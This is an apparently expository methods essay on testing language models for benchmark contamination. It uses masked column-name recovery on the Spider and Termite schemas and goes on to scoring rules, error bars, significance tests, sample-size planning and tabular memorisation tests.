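A model may return the dump with a mask still in place, an added column, a renamed visible column or two tables merged. Before scoring, the script should check that the visible names are unchanged and in order, since otherwise it may compare an answer with the wrong original name. If the check fails, the tester can repeat the request a fixed number of times and then count the missing names as wrong.

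Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses more often on a famous benchmark than on an obscure comparison set, counting refusals as wrong lowers the benchmark's score and can hide contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu also tried an older method, asking a chat model to write out the first items of a dataset. With GPT-4, the results were inconclusive for all 14 dataset parts tested, probably because of safety filters against reproducing copyrighted text.

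Web search is a newer problem, because many current models can look up Spider's schemas and the published password to Termite. If a model looks up a schema, its answers are not evidence about its training data. The tester should use an interface with search and other tools switched off, and check the logs for tool calls. Features that carry information over from earlier chats must also be off. A coding agent needs extra care if it has access to the tester's files, since it could open the unmasked dump.

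### The score and its denominator

Ranaldi and colleagues print the formula for DC-accuracy as

$$\text{DC-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct column names}}{\text{number of columns}}.$$

The denominator must be the number of masked columns rather than all the columns in the database. Some databases have a published score of 0 and others 100 percent, and none could reach 100 percent if unmasked columns were counted.

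Suppose that the workshop's denominator were all 20 columns. If only restored names counted as correct, a model that restored all six would score 6/20, or 30 percent, and could never reach 100. If the 14 visible names that the model copies back also counted, a model that restored nothing would still score 14/20, or 70 percent, and could hardly fall to 0. Both extremes are possible only if the formula counts masked columns alone:

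$$\text{DC-accuracy} = \frac{\text{masked names restored exactly}}{\text{masked names}}.$$

The paper's score of 0.78 for the database `concert_singer` is hard to explain. The database has 21 columns, in tables of seven, seven, five and two. Masking a quarter of each table hides between three and seven names, depending on the rounding rule, and no fraction with a denominator in that range rounds to 0.78. The score could be seven out of nine if the team counted a masked name again wherever it recurred in a foreign-key line. It could also be 14 out of 18, from three draws of six masks each. The paper mentions neither practice.

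### Exact and lenient matching

Suppose a model that has never seen the workshop schema fills in the blanks as follows. The last three columns show which answers count as correct under three scoring rules.

| Original name | Model's answer | Exact | Ignoring case and underscores | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `phone` | `phone_number` | No | No | Yes |
| `mechanic_id` | `mechanic_id` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
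| `customer_id` | `customer_id` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `frame_no` | `frame_number` | No | No | Yes |
| `dropoff_date` | `drop_off_date` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `wobble_mm` | `labour_hours` | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | **2/6 (33%)** | **3/6 (50%)** | **5/6 (83%)** |

The same guesses score anywhere from 33 to 83 percent, depending on how they are scored. The two exact matches are the two names that leak from elsewhere in the dump. Without them, the exact-match score is zero out of four.

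Now suppose a second model has memorised the schema and restores all six names, scoring 100 percent under every rule. It leads the guessing model by 67 points with exact matching, 50 points when case and underscores are ignored and 17 points with matching by meaning. The lead shrinks because lenient rules accept more of a sensible guesser's answers, while the second model's score is already perfect. Under lenient rules, the two models differ mostly on names like `wobble_mm`.

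It is still reasonable to ignore capitalization and underscores when scoring answers. SQL generally ignores capitalization in column names unless they are in quotation marks, so `Age` and `age` are the same column. Underscores do matter in SQL, but Spider's files list each column twice, once in its original form and once as plain words, so a model may have learned `song_release_year` as "song release year". Ignoring both differences gives credit for that kind of recall and accepts few extra guesses.

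Matching by meaning requires a person or model to judge each answer. Golchin and Surdeanu used GPT-4 to decide whether a completion was an exact or near-exact copy, and its decisions agreed with those of human experts on 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset part. But those completions were sentences and longer passages, which are unlikely to closely match the original wording by accident. A column name is one to three words long, so a model could guess a near match, such as `phone_number` for `phone`, without having seen the dataset.

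Scoring by meaning is more useful as a second measure, particularly if the two sets are in different languages. A model that answers `start_time` where Termite has `ora_inizio` gives the right meaning but scores zero under exact matching. If the gap between Spider and Termite shrank sharply when answers were scored by meaning, spelling and language would be likely causes of the gap. However, the workshop example shows that the gap would also shrink if GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider. Reading the answers would help to separate these explanations, so a tester should publish every answer with the scores.

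## Averaging across databases and reading the spread

Ranaldi and colleagues scored each database separately and then averaged the scores. Ranaldi and colleagues report these results for GPT-3.5, in percent:

| DC-accuracy | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.42 (± 33.01) | 13.21 (± 18.70) |
| Lowest to highest | 0 to 100 | 0 to 44.44 |

The paper does not test whether a 20-point gap could arise from the choice of databases, but its appendix lists a score for every database, so anyone can run such a test.

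### The scores behind the averages

| DC-accuracy (%) | Spider databases | Termite databases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | `network_1`, `voter_1` | |
| 78 | `concert_singer` | |
| 52 | `dog_kennels` | |
| 50 | `pets_1`, `poker_player` | |
| 46 | `real_estate_properties` | |
| 44 | | one |
| 43 | `orchestra` | |
| 40 | `cre_Doc_Template_Mgt` | one |
| 33 | | one |
| 22 | `student_transcripts_tracking` | |
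| 20 | `employee_hire_evaluation` | |
| 16 | `battle_death`, `wta_1` | |
| 14 | | one |
| 0 | `car_1`, `course_teach`, `flight_2`, `museum_visit`, `singer`, `tvshow` | six |

The medians, standard errors, tests and sample sizes that follow are recalculations from these scores. Ranaldi and colleagues did not publish them.

The table has 19 Spider databases, although the validation set has 20. The missing one is `world_1`, which appears in the paper's results on SQL accuracy. The published mean is consistent with an average over 19 databases. The rounded scores in the table average 33.3 percent, while dividing their sum by 20 would give 31.7 percent.

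Ranaldi and colleagues also make a small miscount. They write that seven Spider dumps, or 35 percent, scored above 40 percent accuracy, but their appendix lists eight. They compare the seven with two Termite databases, one of which scored exactly 40 percent, so a fair count should also include the Spider database that scored exactly 40. With a threshold of 40 percent or higher, the counts are 9 of 19 on Spider and 2 of 10 on Termite.

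GPT-3.5 restored none of the masked column names in 6 of the 19 Spider databases and 6 of the 10 Termite databases. Its median score was 22 percent on Spider and 0 on Termite. Its mean of 33 percent on Spider combines databases where it restored none of the names, others where it restored about half, and two where it restored all of them.

### What the plus-or-minus figure measures

A reader could easily take "33.42 (± 33.01)" to mean that the true average lies somewhere between 0 and 66. The ± is in fact a standard deviation, which measures how much the databases differ from one another. For $n$ databases with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and mean $\bar{s}$, it is

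$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

Putting the rounded scores into this formula gives 33.0 for Spider and 18.6 for Termite, which match the published figures apart from rounding.

The uncertainty of the mean is a different quantity, the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

It comes to 7.6 points for Spider and 5.9 for Termite. Adding more databases of the same kind would leave the standard deviation about the same, because the databases would still differ as much as before. The standard error would shrink, because the average of many databases varies less than the average of a few.

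Papers often don't say whether the spread they report is a standard deviation or a standard error. An author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to specify which it is. The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. Termite's figure of 13.21 ± 18.70 has this problem, because the lower end is negative and a model can't restore a negative share of names.

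Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in brackets beside each mean, together with the number of questions and of any groups they fall into. Applied to the masked-name test, with databases as the groups, this gives:

| | Databases | Mean (standard error) | Standard deviation | Median | Databases at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 19 | 33.4 (7.6) | 33.0 | 22 | 6 |
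| Termite | 10 | 13.2 (5.9) | 18.7 | 0 | 6 |

The number of hidden names belongs in such a table too, but Ranaldi and colleagues do not report it.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a model restores 2 of 2 hidden names in one database and 3 of 12 in another. The database-level average is the mean of the two scores, 100 and 25 percent, which is 62.5 percent. The pooled average is the total number of correct names divided by the total number of hidden names, which is 5 out of 14, or 35.7 percent.

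The database-level average better measures how well a model knows a typical database, while the pooled average better measures how often it can restore a typical column name. Ranaldi and colleagues used the database-level average, which suits a contamination test because schemas usually appear in training data as whole files, and a model that knows one column is more likely to know the others.

The drawback is that a small database counts as much as a large one. *Spider Schema*, an online listing of the tables and columns in 166 Spider databases, shows seven columns in `network_1`, nine in `voter_1` and 49 in `dog_kennels`. The first two have perfect scores, and their 16 columns contribute 10.5 points of Spider's 33.4 average, nearly a third. `dog_kennels` contributes 2.7 points.

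A pooled average would give the two perfect scores much less weight, but it would not necessarily be lower, because several of the databases that scored zero are small too. The paper doesn't give the number of names hidden in each database, so the pooled average can't be calculated. The table sizes don't resolve this. Hiding a quarter of the column names in each `dog_kennels` table would hide at most 16 names, even rounding up for every table, and no fraction with a denominator of 16 or less rounds to the published 0.52. The 0.78 for `concert_singer` can't be reproduced from its table sizes either.

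A tester who has the counts should report both averages, but should not calculate the pooled average's error bar as if every hidden name were a separate trial. With a quarter of all columns hidden, there would be about 109 names on Spider and 56 on Termite. If the pooled averages were also 33 and 13 percent, treating the names as separate trials would put both standard errors at about 4.5 points. The gap would then be more than three times its own standard error, which would make the evidence look overwhelming.

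Names from the same schema are not independent trials, because a model that has memorised a schema tends to get many of its names right together. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between answers within a group. On one such test, DROP, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the naive one. The database-level average largely avoids the problem, because each database contributes a single score.

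### How far one name can move a score

The databases in both sets average about 22 columns, so hiding a quarter of them leaves five or six blanks. Each correct name then adds 17 to 20 points to a database's score.

Termite's results suggest that some databases had even fewer blanks. Its four scores above zero match the fractions 4/9, 2/5, 1/3 and 1/7. Together with six zeros, these fractions give the published mean of 13.21 and standard deviation of 18.70. The real counts could be multiples of these, such as 2 out of 6 instead of 1 out of 3. But if the fractions are the real counts, GPT-3.5 restored only eight names in all of Termite. In that case, one more correct answer in the database with three blanks would have raised Termite's average by 3.3 points.

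Small databases are also more likely to produce extreme scores. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of restoring each hidden name, independently of the others. With three blanks, it gets all of them right 4 percent of the time and none of them 30 percent of the time. With twelve blanks, it gets none right less than 1 percent of the time and almost never gets all of them.

The Spider results fit this pattern. `network_1`, `voter_1`, `course_teach`, `poker_player`, `museum_visit` and `flight_2` have 7 to 13 columns each, and all except `poker_player` scored either 0 or 100 percent. Three of the largest databases, `real_estate_properties`, `wta_1` and `dog_kennels`, have 37 to 49 columns and scored between 16 and 52 percent.

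Chance in small databases explains only part of the spread. If GPT-3.5 had the same one-in-three chance of restoring every hidden name in Spider, with five or six blanks per database, the standard deviation would be about 20 points. Some databases have fewer blanks, which would raise that a little, but the actual figure is 33. Some Spider schemas were evidently much easier for GPT-3.5 to restore than others. It may have memorised those schemas, or their names may be easier to guess, and we can't tell which from the standard deviation.

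### Why the highest score is weak evidence

Ranaldi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 scored perfectly on two Spider databases, while its best score on Termite was 44 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons.

One is that the two databases are small. Under the masking rules, a perfect score probably took no more than three correct names in `network_1` and four in `voter_1`.

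The other is that Spider had almost twice as many databases, so it had more chances to produce an extreme score. With three blanks per database, the model with a one-in-three chance on each name has a 51 percent chance of at least one perfect score in 19 databases and a 31 percent chance in ten, although its ability is the same in both sets.

In the published results, two of the 19 Spider databases had perfect scores. If Ranaldi and colleagues had tested only ten of the 19, chosen at random, they would have missed both 21 percent of the time, and the highest Spider score would then have been at most 78 percent. Ranges are not very informative for comparing sets unless the sets have the same number of databases of similar sizes. Medians and quartiles are safer summaries because they don't tend to grow with the number of databases.

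### Whether chance could explain the gap

A significance test estimates how often a gap of 20 points would turn up if the two sets did not really differ. To apply one, it helps to treat the databases as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, as Miller does with benchmark questions.

The choice of databases adds uncertainty on both sides of the comparison, even though the Spider databases are the validation set the tester wants to know about, not a sample. The tester also wants to know whether GPT-3.5 did better on these databases than it could have done by guessing. Some databases are easier to guess than others, and the 19 could happen to include several easy ones.

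The calculation takes five steps:

1. Find the standard error of each mean. These are $33.01/\sqrt{19} = 7.6$ points for Spider and $18.70/\sqrt{10} = 5.9$ for Termite.
2. Combine them to get the standard error of the gap, $\sqrt{7.6^2 + 5.9^2} = 9.6$ points.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result is $t = 20.2/9.6 = 2.1$.
4. Look up how often chance alone would produce a $t$ this far from zero. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, gives $p = 0.045$, or about one time in 22.
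5. Work out a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap. With so few databases, the multiplier is 2.05 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 39.9 points.

The gap is just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval is more informative than the significance test because it shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. The results are compatible with a gap of 2 points, which would be too small to matter in practice, and with a gap of 38 points, which would be very large.

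The t-test is also questionable here because it assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption holds well for large samples, but this sample has only 29 scores, of which 12 are zero and two are 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that error bars based on this assumption suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually much too narrow for small, specialised ones. Their title gives the cutoff as a few hundred data points, well above the 29 in the masked-name test.

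Two other tests don't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares each of the 19 Spider scores with each of the 10 Termite scores, 190 pairs in all. Spider's score is higher in 115 pairs and lower in 38, and the other 37 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives $U = 133.5$, where 95 would mean no difference. The $p$-value is about 0.07.

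A permutation test starts by assuming that the labels "Spider" and "Termite" make no difference to the scores, so any other way of assigning them would have been just as likely. The tester pools all 29 scores, splits them at random into groups of 19 and 10, and records the difference between the group means. After many thousands of random splits, the $p$-value is the share in which the difference was at least as large as the observed one. There are about 20 million possible splits, and a good approximation to the result from all of them gives $p \approx 0.09$.

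| Test | What it compares | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Means, allowing for different spreads | 0.045 |
| Mann–Whitney | Order of the scores | 0.07 |
| Permutation | Means, after shuffling the labels | 0.09 |

These p-values are two-sided, so they also count gaps in Termite's favour. A one-sided test is defensible because Ranaldi and colleagues, like anyone testing for contamination, expected the gap to favour Spider. It would halve all three values and bring them below 0.05. But a conclusion that depends on the choice of test is not firm, and a tester should make that choice before seeing the scores.

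None of these tests can identify what caused the gap. If GPT-3.5 did worse on Termite because the column names were Italian, adding more databases of the same kind would only make the gap more statistically significant.

### How much rests on a few databases

Without `network_1` and `voter_1`, Spider's mean falls from 33.4 to 25.5 percent. The gap shrinks to about 12 points, with $t \approx 1.5$ and $p \approx 0.15$. Leaving out only one of the two raises the t-test's $p$-value to about 0.09.

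The true gap isn't necessarily 12 points, because removing the best results from only one set is bound to shrink the difference. Excluding those databases would be justified only if there were a reason unrelated to their scores, such as proof that both schemas were widely available before Spider. Their resemblance to a course exercise and a demonstration program suggests that they were, but no document confirms it.

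If we drop the two highest and two lowest scores from Spider, and the highest and lowest from Termite, the means are 28.9 and 11.0 percent. The means still differ by 18 points, and the medians differ by 22, so the two perfect scores alone don't create the gap. They matter because, with so few databases, one or two can decide whether a test comes out significant.

The missing `world_1` could have done the same. If GPT-3.5 had scored zero on it, the gap would have been 18.4 points and Welch's test would have given $p \approx 0.06$. A perfect score would have widened the gap to 23.4 points, with $p \approx 0.03$. Ranaldi and colleagues do not explain why they left it out.

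### Repeating the masks

Repeating the random masking reduces only the uncertainty that comes from which columns the script happens to hide. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between databases, and repeating the masking doesn't reduce it.

Miller makes the same distinction for questions that a model answers several times. In his example, answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

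Repetition probably helps less in the masked-name test, because databases differ so much. If we roughly assume that Ranaldi and colleagues masked each database once, with five or six independent blanks, repeating the masking indefinitely would reduce the standard error of the gap from 9.6 points to about 8. Doubling the number of databases in both sets instead would reduce it to 6.8.

The analysis has to group repeated masks by database. Masking ten databases a hundred times each gives ten well-measured scores. If the tester treats the thousand results as independent, the error bars will be far too small.

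Lowering the temperature is also a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller warns against it because it can change the average score and turn random variation within questions into fixed differences between them. Suppose a model gives the right column name 60 percent of the time at its normal temperature. At zero it will probably always give that name and score 1 on that column instead of 0.6. A column it gets right 40 percent of the time may score 0. A temperature of zero still makes sense if the tester wants to know which name the model is most likely to give.

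If a model's interface provides token probabilities, the tester can instead score each hidden name by the probability the model assigns to it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is better than sampling because it removes the randomness and gives partial credit when the correct name was nearly the model's top prediction.

### Error bars for a handful of databases

Miller considers the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, unnecessary for ordinary evaluations, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes. The masked-name test has one, since a tester first picks databases and then picks columns within them. A bootstrap can follow the same two stages:

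1. From the 19 Spider databases, draw 19 at random with replacement, so that some occur twice or more and others not at all. Draw ten from Termite in the same way.
2. For each database drawn, take its repeated masks and draw the same number of them, again with replacement.
3. Average the scores within each database, then across each set, and note the gap.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps is the confidence interval.

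The second stage counts some of the mask noise twice, which makes the interval slightly too wide. With many masks per database, the effect is small.

Ten databases are few even for a bootstrap, because it can only resample the observed scores. No Termite database scored above 44 percent, so every resampled Termite average will include only scores of 44 percent or less, even if one in ten databases of this kind would have scored 80 percent.

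Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, among others, for small benchmarks and provide a simple software library for them. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible success rates and narrows it as results come in, so a perfect score on three names counts as weaker evidence than a perfect score on twelve. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible at the start, the estimate is 80 percent after three out of three and 93 percent after twelve out of twelve. A fuller model would estimate a rate for each database and an average rate for each set at the same time. This requires the number of hidden names in every database, which is another reason to publish those counts.

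### How many databases a test needs

A tester can work out in advance how many databases it takes to detect a gap of a given size. For two sets of equal size, Miller's formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\text{SD}_1^2 + \text{SD}_2^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of databases in each set and $\delta$ is the true gap. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With the standard deviations from Spider and Termite and a gap of 20 points,

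$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.330^2 + 0.187^2)}{0.20^2} = 28.2,$$

so each set needs 29 databases. A gap of 10 points takes 113 per set and one of 5 points takes about 450, since halving the gap quadruples the number.

With 19 and 10 databases, the chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points was only a little better than even. For an 80 percent chance, the true gap would have had to be about 27 points. In a test this weak, a gap is statistically significant mainly when luck has made it look larger than it is, so a significant gap will often shrink if someone repeats the test with more databases.

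A tester could easily add Spider databases by using all 166 schemas in the online listing instead of only the validation ones. But with 166 Spider databases and ten from Termite, the standard error of the gap would still be about 6.4 points, and adding more Spider databases could never bring it below the 5.9 points that come from Termite alone. The Termite comparison set limits the precision, and it is harder to enlarge because somebody has to write new schemas for it.

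Pairing each new schema with a benchmark database on the same subject can reduce the number of new schemas needed, if the two tend to score high or low together. The tester then analyses the difference within each pair, much as Miller recommends for two models that answer the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the value he uses as an illustration, 17 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 20 points. Nobody has measured how strongly the scores of such pairs correlate.

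All these numbers use standard deviations from one old model and one pair of datasets. A newer model may restore far more names or far fewer, and its scores may spread differently. A pilot with about ten databases per set gives a first estimate of the new standard deviations, but an estimate from so few is unreliable, so it is wise to plan for more databases than the formula requires. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses earlier results to plan the precision of new language-model evaluations in general. In the masked-name test, the sources are the databases and the problems are the hidden names.

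## Telling recall of a schema from a good guess

Ranaldi and colleagues concede that a model can deduce hidden column names from the rest of the schema, although they expect this to be much easier for a model that has seen the database. The score therefore reflects both recall and guesswork, in proportions that depend on which names the script happened to hide.

Neither the hidden column names nor GPT-3.5's answers were published, so readers can't check whether its 33 percent score on Spider came from common names like `id` and `name` or from names that only a model familiar with Spider would produce.

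### How much evidence one name carries

Suppose a model that has seen a schema correctly predicts a particular masked name with probability $s$, and an equally capable model that has not seen it does so with probability $g$. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model being tested has seen the schema by $s/g$.

A model that had seen the schema might restore a column called `id` with probability 0.95, and a guesser who had not might get it with probability 0.90. The ratio is 1.06, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model has seen the schema. The ratio is 500 for a name that the model would restore half the time and the guesser would get once in a thousand tries.

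Spider's validation databases contain names of both sorts:

| Hidden name | Database | What an outsider would guess | Evidence from a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | `network_1` | The same, since most tables about people have this column | Almost none |
| `Singer_ID` | `concert_singer` | The same, since it repeats the table's name | Almost none |
| `Song_release_year` | `concert_singer` | The right idea, in one of several wordings | Weak |
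| `pet_age` | `pets_1` | `PetAge`, to match `PetID` and `PetType` beside it | Moderate |
| `Pixel_aspect_ratio_PAR` | `tvshow` | The full term or the abbreviation, but rarely both | Strong |
| `Edispl` (engine displacement) | `car_1` | `Displacement` or `EngineSize` | Strong |
| `Hight_definition_TV` | `tvshow` | The correct spelling | Very strong |

The evidence from `pet_age` is lost if the script ignores capitalization and underscores, because `PetAge` then counts as correct too. Ignoring them is reasonable for the main score, but the tester should also record which answers match the original character for character.

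The rest of the schema can make an odd name easy to guess. The table with `Pixel_aspect_ratio_PAR` also has `Pay_per_view_PPV`, which follows the same unusual pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 46 percent on `real_estate_properties`, where 41 percent of the names are abbreviations. This is weak evidence of recall because the abbreviations come in numbered series, such as `apt_feature_1`, `apt_feature_2` and `apt_feature_3`, so a model can usually fill a gap by counting.

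Counting abbreviations is a poor way to measure how hard a schema is to guess. GPT-3.5's scores average 30 percent on the seven Spider databases where at least 9 percent of the names are abbreviations, only slightly below its 35 percent average on the other twelve. GPT-3.5 scored zero on `car_1`, where few names are abbreviations or compounds, and 100 percent on `network_1`, whose seven columns include `ID`, `name`, `grade` and two copies of `student_id`. A perfect score on names like these is weaker evidence of recall than correctly predicting the single name `Edispl` would be.

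### Models have naming habits

When language models guess a name, they tend to choose a plausible one. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed that small models often ignore the tools (outside programs) they are offered and call nonexistent ones with plausible names. They attribute this to naming conventions that the models picked up in training.

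To find which names a model favours, one study gave it a description of a calorie-counting tool, whose real name was `DietTool`, and sampled 32 names. The most frequent answers were `diet_tracker` (five times) and `diet_insights` (four), followed by `calorie_tracker`, `nutri_guide` and `eatwise` (three each). These names are all lower-case, usually with underscores between words, but even the most frequent one made up only 16 percent of the samples. A model's habits make some names much likelier than others, but they don't make an exact match certain. A hidden column name is often easier to guess, because the neighbouring columns narrow down both its meaning and its style.

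Lee and colleagues then scored each sampled name by its "peakedness", the number of other samples that were nearly the same. Two names counted as nearly the same if the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other was at most 20 percent of the length of the longest name in the batch. They gave each tool its highest-scoring name. With the new names, one 8-billion-parameter model made 80 percent fewer errors in which it invented a tool.

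The same study also found that naming preferences partly carry over between models. A Llama model distinguished similar tools better with new names that a Qwen model favoured than with the original names. People share these preferences too. In a blind comparison of 199 tools, three annotators preferred the new name in over half of their judgements and the original in about a tenth. A database designer may therefore choose the same name that a model would guess, and the match will look like recall.

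Repeating the prompt does not distinguish recall from a good guess. Lee and colleagues confirmed that peakedness, a measure from contamination research of how closely a model's repeated answers agree, rises by up to 26 percent when they train a model repeatedly on the same tool descriptions. But a model that answers `age` in all 32 samples may have seen this schema many times, or thousands of other schemas with an `age` column.

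### Why stronger models are harder to test

Better guessing raises a model's scores on both the benchmark and the comparison set. It also narrows the gap between the two scores, even if the model remembers just as much.

Let $k$ be the share of hidden names that the model remembers, and suppose that it guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Its score on the benchmark is

$$r_{\text{public}} = k + (1-k)\,g.$$

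On an unseen set whose names are equally easy to guess, the score is simply $g$. The gap is

$$r_{\text{public}} - r_{\text{unseen}} = k\,(1-g).$$

Remembering a name only adds to the score if the model would not have guessed it anyway. Here is what happens to three models that each remember 30 percent of the names:

| Success rate when guessing | Score on the benchmark | Score on the unseen set | Gap |
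|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 6 points |

The model that guesses best looks the least contaminated. If the scores vary as much as before, detecting a gap of 6 points instead of 27 also takes about 20 times as many databases. In practice, $k$ may rise too, because larger models tend to memorise more, so the gap could grow or shrink from one model to the next.

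One remedy is to hide only names that nobody can guess. In the formula, $g$ is then close to zero and the gap is close to $k$, however capable the model is.

### Knowing the names without the rows

Tests that ask for the data in a table largely avoid the problem of guessing. In an earlier paper on tabular data, Bordt and colleagues separate three things a model may have:

- *Knowledge* is information about a dataset, such as who collected it, which values are allowed and what the columns are called.
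- *Learning* is the ability to do tasks that depend on how the data are distributed, such as predicting one value from the others.
- *Memorisation* means knowing more about particular rows than anyone could infer from that distribution.

Correctly predicting a column name is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model has seen the dataset. Someone chose that name, and another person or a model may independently choose the same one. A patient's exact blood-sugar reading, by contrast, is partly random, so a model that consistently reproduces such readings must have seen them.

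For memorisation, Bordt and colleagues devised four tests, all of which start from the text file that holds the table:

1. The *header test* shows the model the first few rows, cut off partway through, and asks it to continue. It passes if it reproduces at least the next row.
2. The *row completion test* shows consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next one.
3. The *feature completion test* shows one row without a highly distinctive value, such as a person's name or a number with many decimal places, and asks for that value.
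4. The *first token test* is like row completion but scores only the first token of the next row. The score to beat is that of simple statistical predictors.

They ran these tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of zero. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 250 for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Next row: GPT-3.5 | Next row: GPT-4 | Missing value: GPT-3.5 | Missing value: GPT-4 |
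|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (passengers) | 194 | 222 | 238 | 236 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 18 | 79 | 237 | 243 |
| Adult Income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FICO (credit records) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both models could give the column names of the first four datasets. They passed the header test on the first three, but on Adult Income they could not continue from a random place in the file. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because programmers often print the first few rows of a dataset in notebooks shared online.

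The counts can mislead because some rows are easy to get right by accident. In one FICO run shown in the paper, the only correct row was −9 repeated, and many rows in that dataset are identical to it. On the first token test, GPT-3.5 scored 48 percent on FICO and GPT-4 scored 31 percent, while the best simple predictor scored 47 percent. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each case by hand, weighing the number of matches against how varied the data were. They consider a positive result definitive evidence that the model memorised at least part of a dataset, but warn that a model may have memorised data that no prompt brings out.

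A model can know a dataset's column names without having memorised its rows, as the FICO dataset illustrates. The prompt gave the complete column lists of five other datasets as examples, then FICO's name and its first column, `RiskPerformance`. The model listed the other 23 columns, including `NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec` and `MSinceMostRecentInqexcl7days`. These names are too specific to guess, so they are strong evidence that the model had seen the column list, but no evidence that it had seen the credit records, which require a usage agreement to access.

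Published discussion of a dataset does not guarantee that a model learns its schema. Papers since 1997 have discussed a dataset of pneumonia patients' hospital records, but nobody has released the data publicly. When Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither could name the columns.

Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset that Kaggle released in 2022, allows a comparison between models trained before and after its release. Versions of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021 could not supply its column names, which include `CryoSleep` and `VRDeck`. A later version, with training data up to December 2023, supplied them but showed no sign of having memorised rows. The older versions' failure confirms that the names are hard to guess even for a capable model, so the later version's success is good evidence that its training data included them.

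### A framework with controls built in

Silvestri and colleagues also test for knowledge of a table's contents, but they compare each model's score with the scores of simple guessers and with its own score on altered copies of the same table. Each question has five options. In a *completion* question, the model chooses the set of values hidden from a row. In an *existence* question, it chooses which of five complete rows is in the dataset.

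They prepare four versions of each table:

| Version | What changes | What a model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | Everything |
| Resampled | Each column's values are drawn again independently of the other columns | How common each value is |
| Swapped | Every category is replaced by another, and numbers are reflected within their range | The columns' names and the pattern of the rows |
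| Renamed | Columns become `f1`, `f2` and so on, and categories become codes | The numbers and the pattern of the rows |

In the swapped version, if ages run from 17 to 90, an age of 39 becomes 90 − 39 + 17 = 68. Every version draws its questions from the same rows and columns, so a difference in scores comes from the change to the data, not from the choice of questions.

The simplest guesser picks one of the five options at random and is right 20 percent of the time. Another picks the option whose values are most common in their columns. In a column of categories, it estimates how probable a value is by

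$$p = \frac{n + 1}{N + D + 1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the value occurs in the column, $N$ is the number of entries, and $D$ is the number of different values. For numbers, the guesser counts how many entries fall in the same interval. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A third guesser uses the same probabilities but draws an option at random, favouring the likelier ones.

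Silvestri and colleagues compare a model with a guesser using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of them got right. If the model alone was right on $b$ questions and the guesser alone on $c$, the test calculates how often a split at least this favourable to the model would occur if the two were equally good. They call a dataset contaminated for a model if the model beats random choice on the real version with a $p$-value below 0.01.

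By this rule, they found contamination in four of eight public datasets. All six open-weight models in their results tested positive on Adult Income and Titanic, five on a dataset of credit-card customers, and four on Iris, a classic table of flower measurements. None tested positive on the other four public datasets or on a synthetic dataset they generated as a control.

### Why beating chance is not enough

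The rule sets a low bar, as Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge. They treat a win over random choice as the weakest grade of evidence and a win over all three guessers as stronger. Their own results show why the difference matters. These are the completion scores of the six models, from lowest to highest:

| Version | Adult Income | Credit-card customers |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 44–72% | 20–81% |
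| Resampled | 32–57% | 21–41% |
| Swapped | 15–23% | 17–32% |
| Renamed | 12–25% | 36–68% |

The resampled version of Adult Income contains no original rows, except by coincidence, yet the models scored well above the 20 percent expected by chance. They may have known which values are common in this dataset, or which are common among people generally. Each model scored 7 to 16 points higher on the real version, but even that margin could come from common sense. For example, one published question describes a man who attended a professional school, works 67 hours a week and earns over $50,000. Only one of the five options lists a professional occupation. Of the other four, three list farm or fishery work and one lists clerical work, and two of these four give an age in the eighties.

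On the credit-card data, four of the six models did better after meaningless codes replaced the column names. This is probably because the table lists several monthly bills for each customer. A hidden bill tends to resemble the same customer's bills from nearby months, whereas the wrong options come from the whole column. The models could also have recognised the numbers, which this version leaves unchanged, but recall alone does not explain why removing the names would help.

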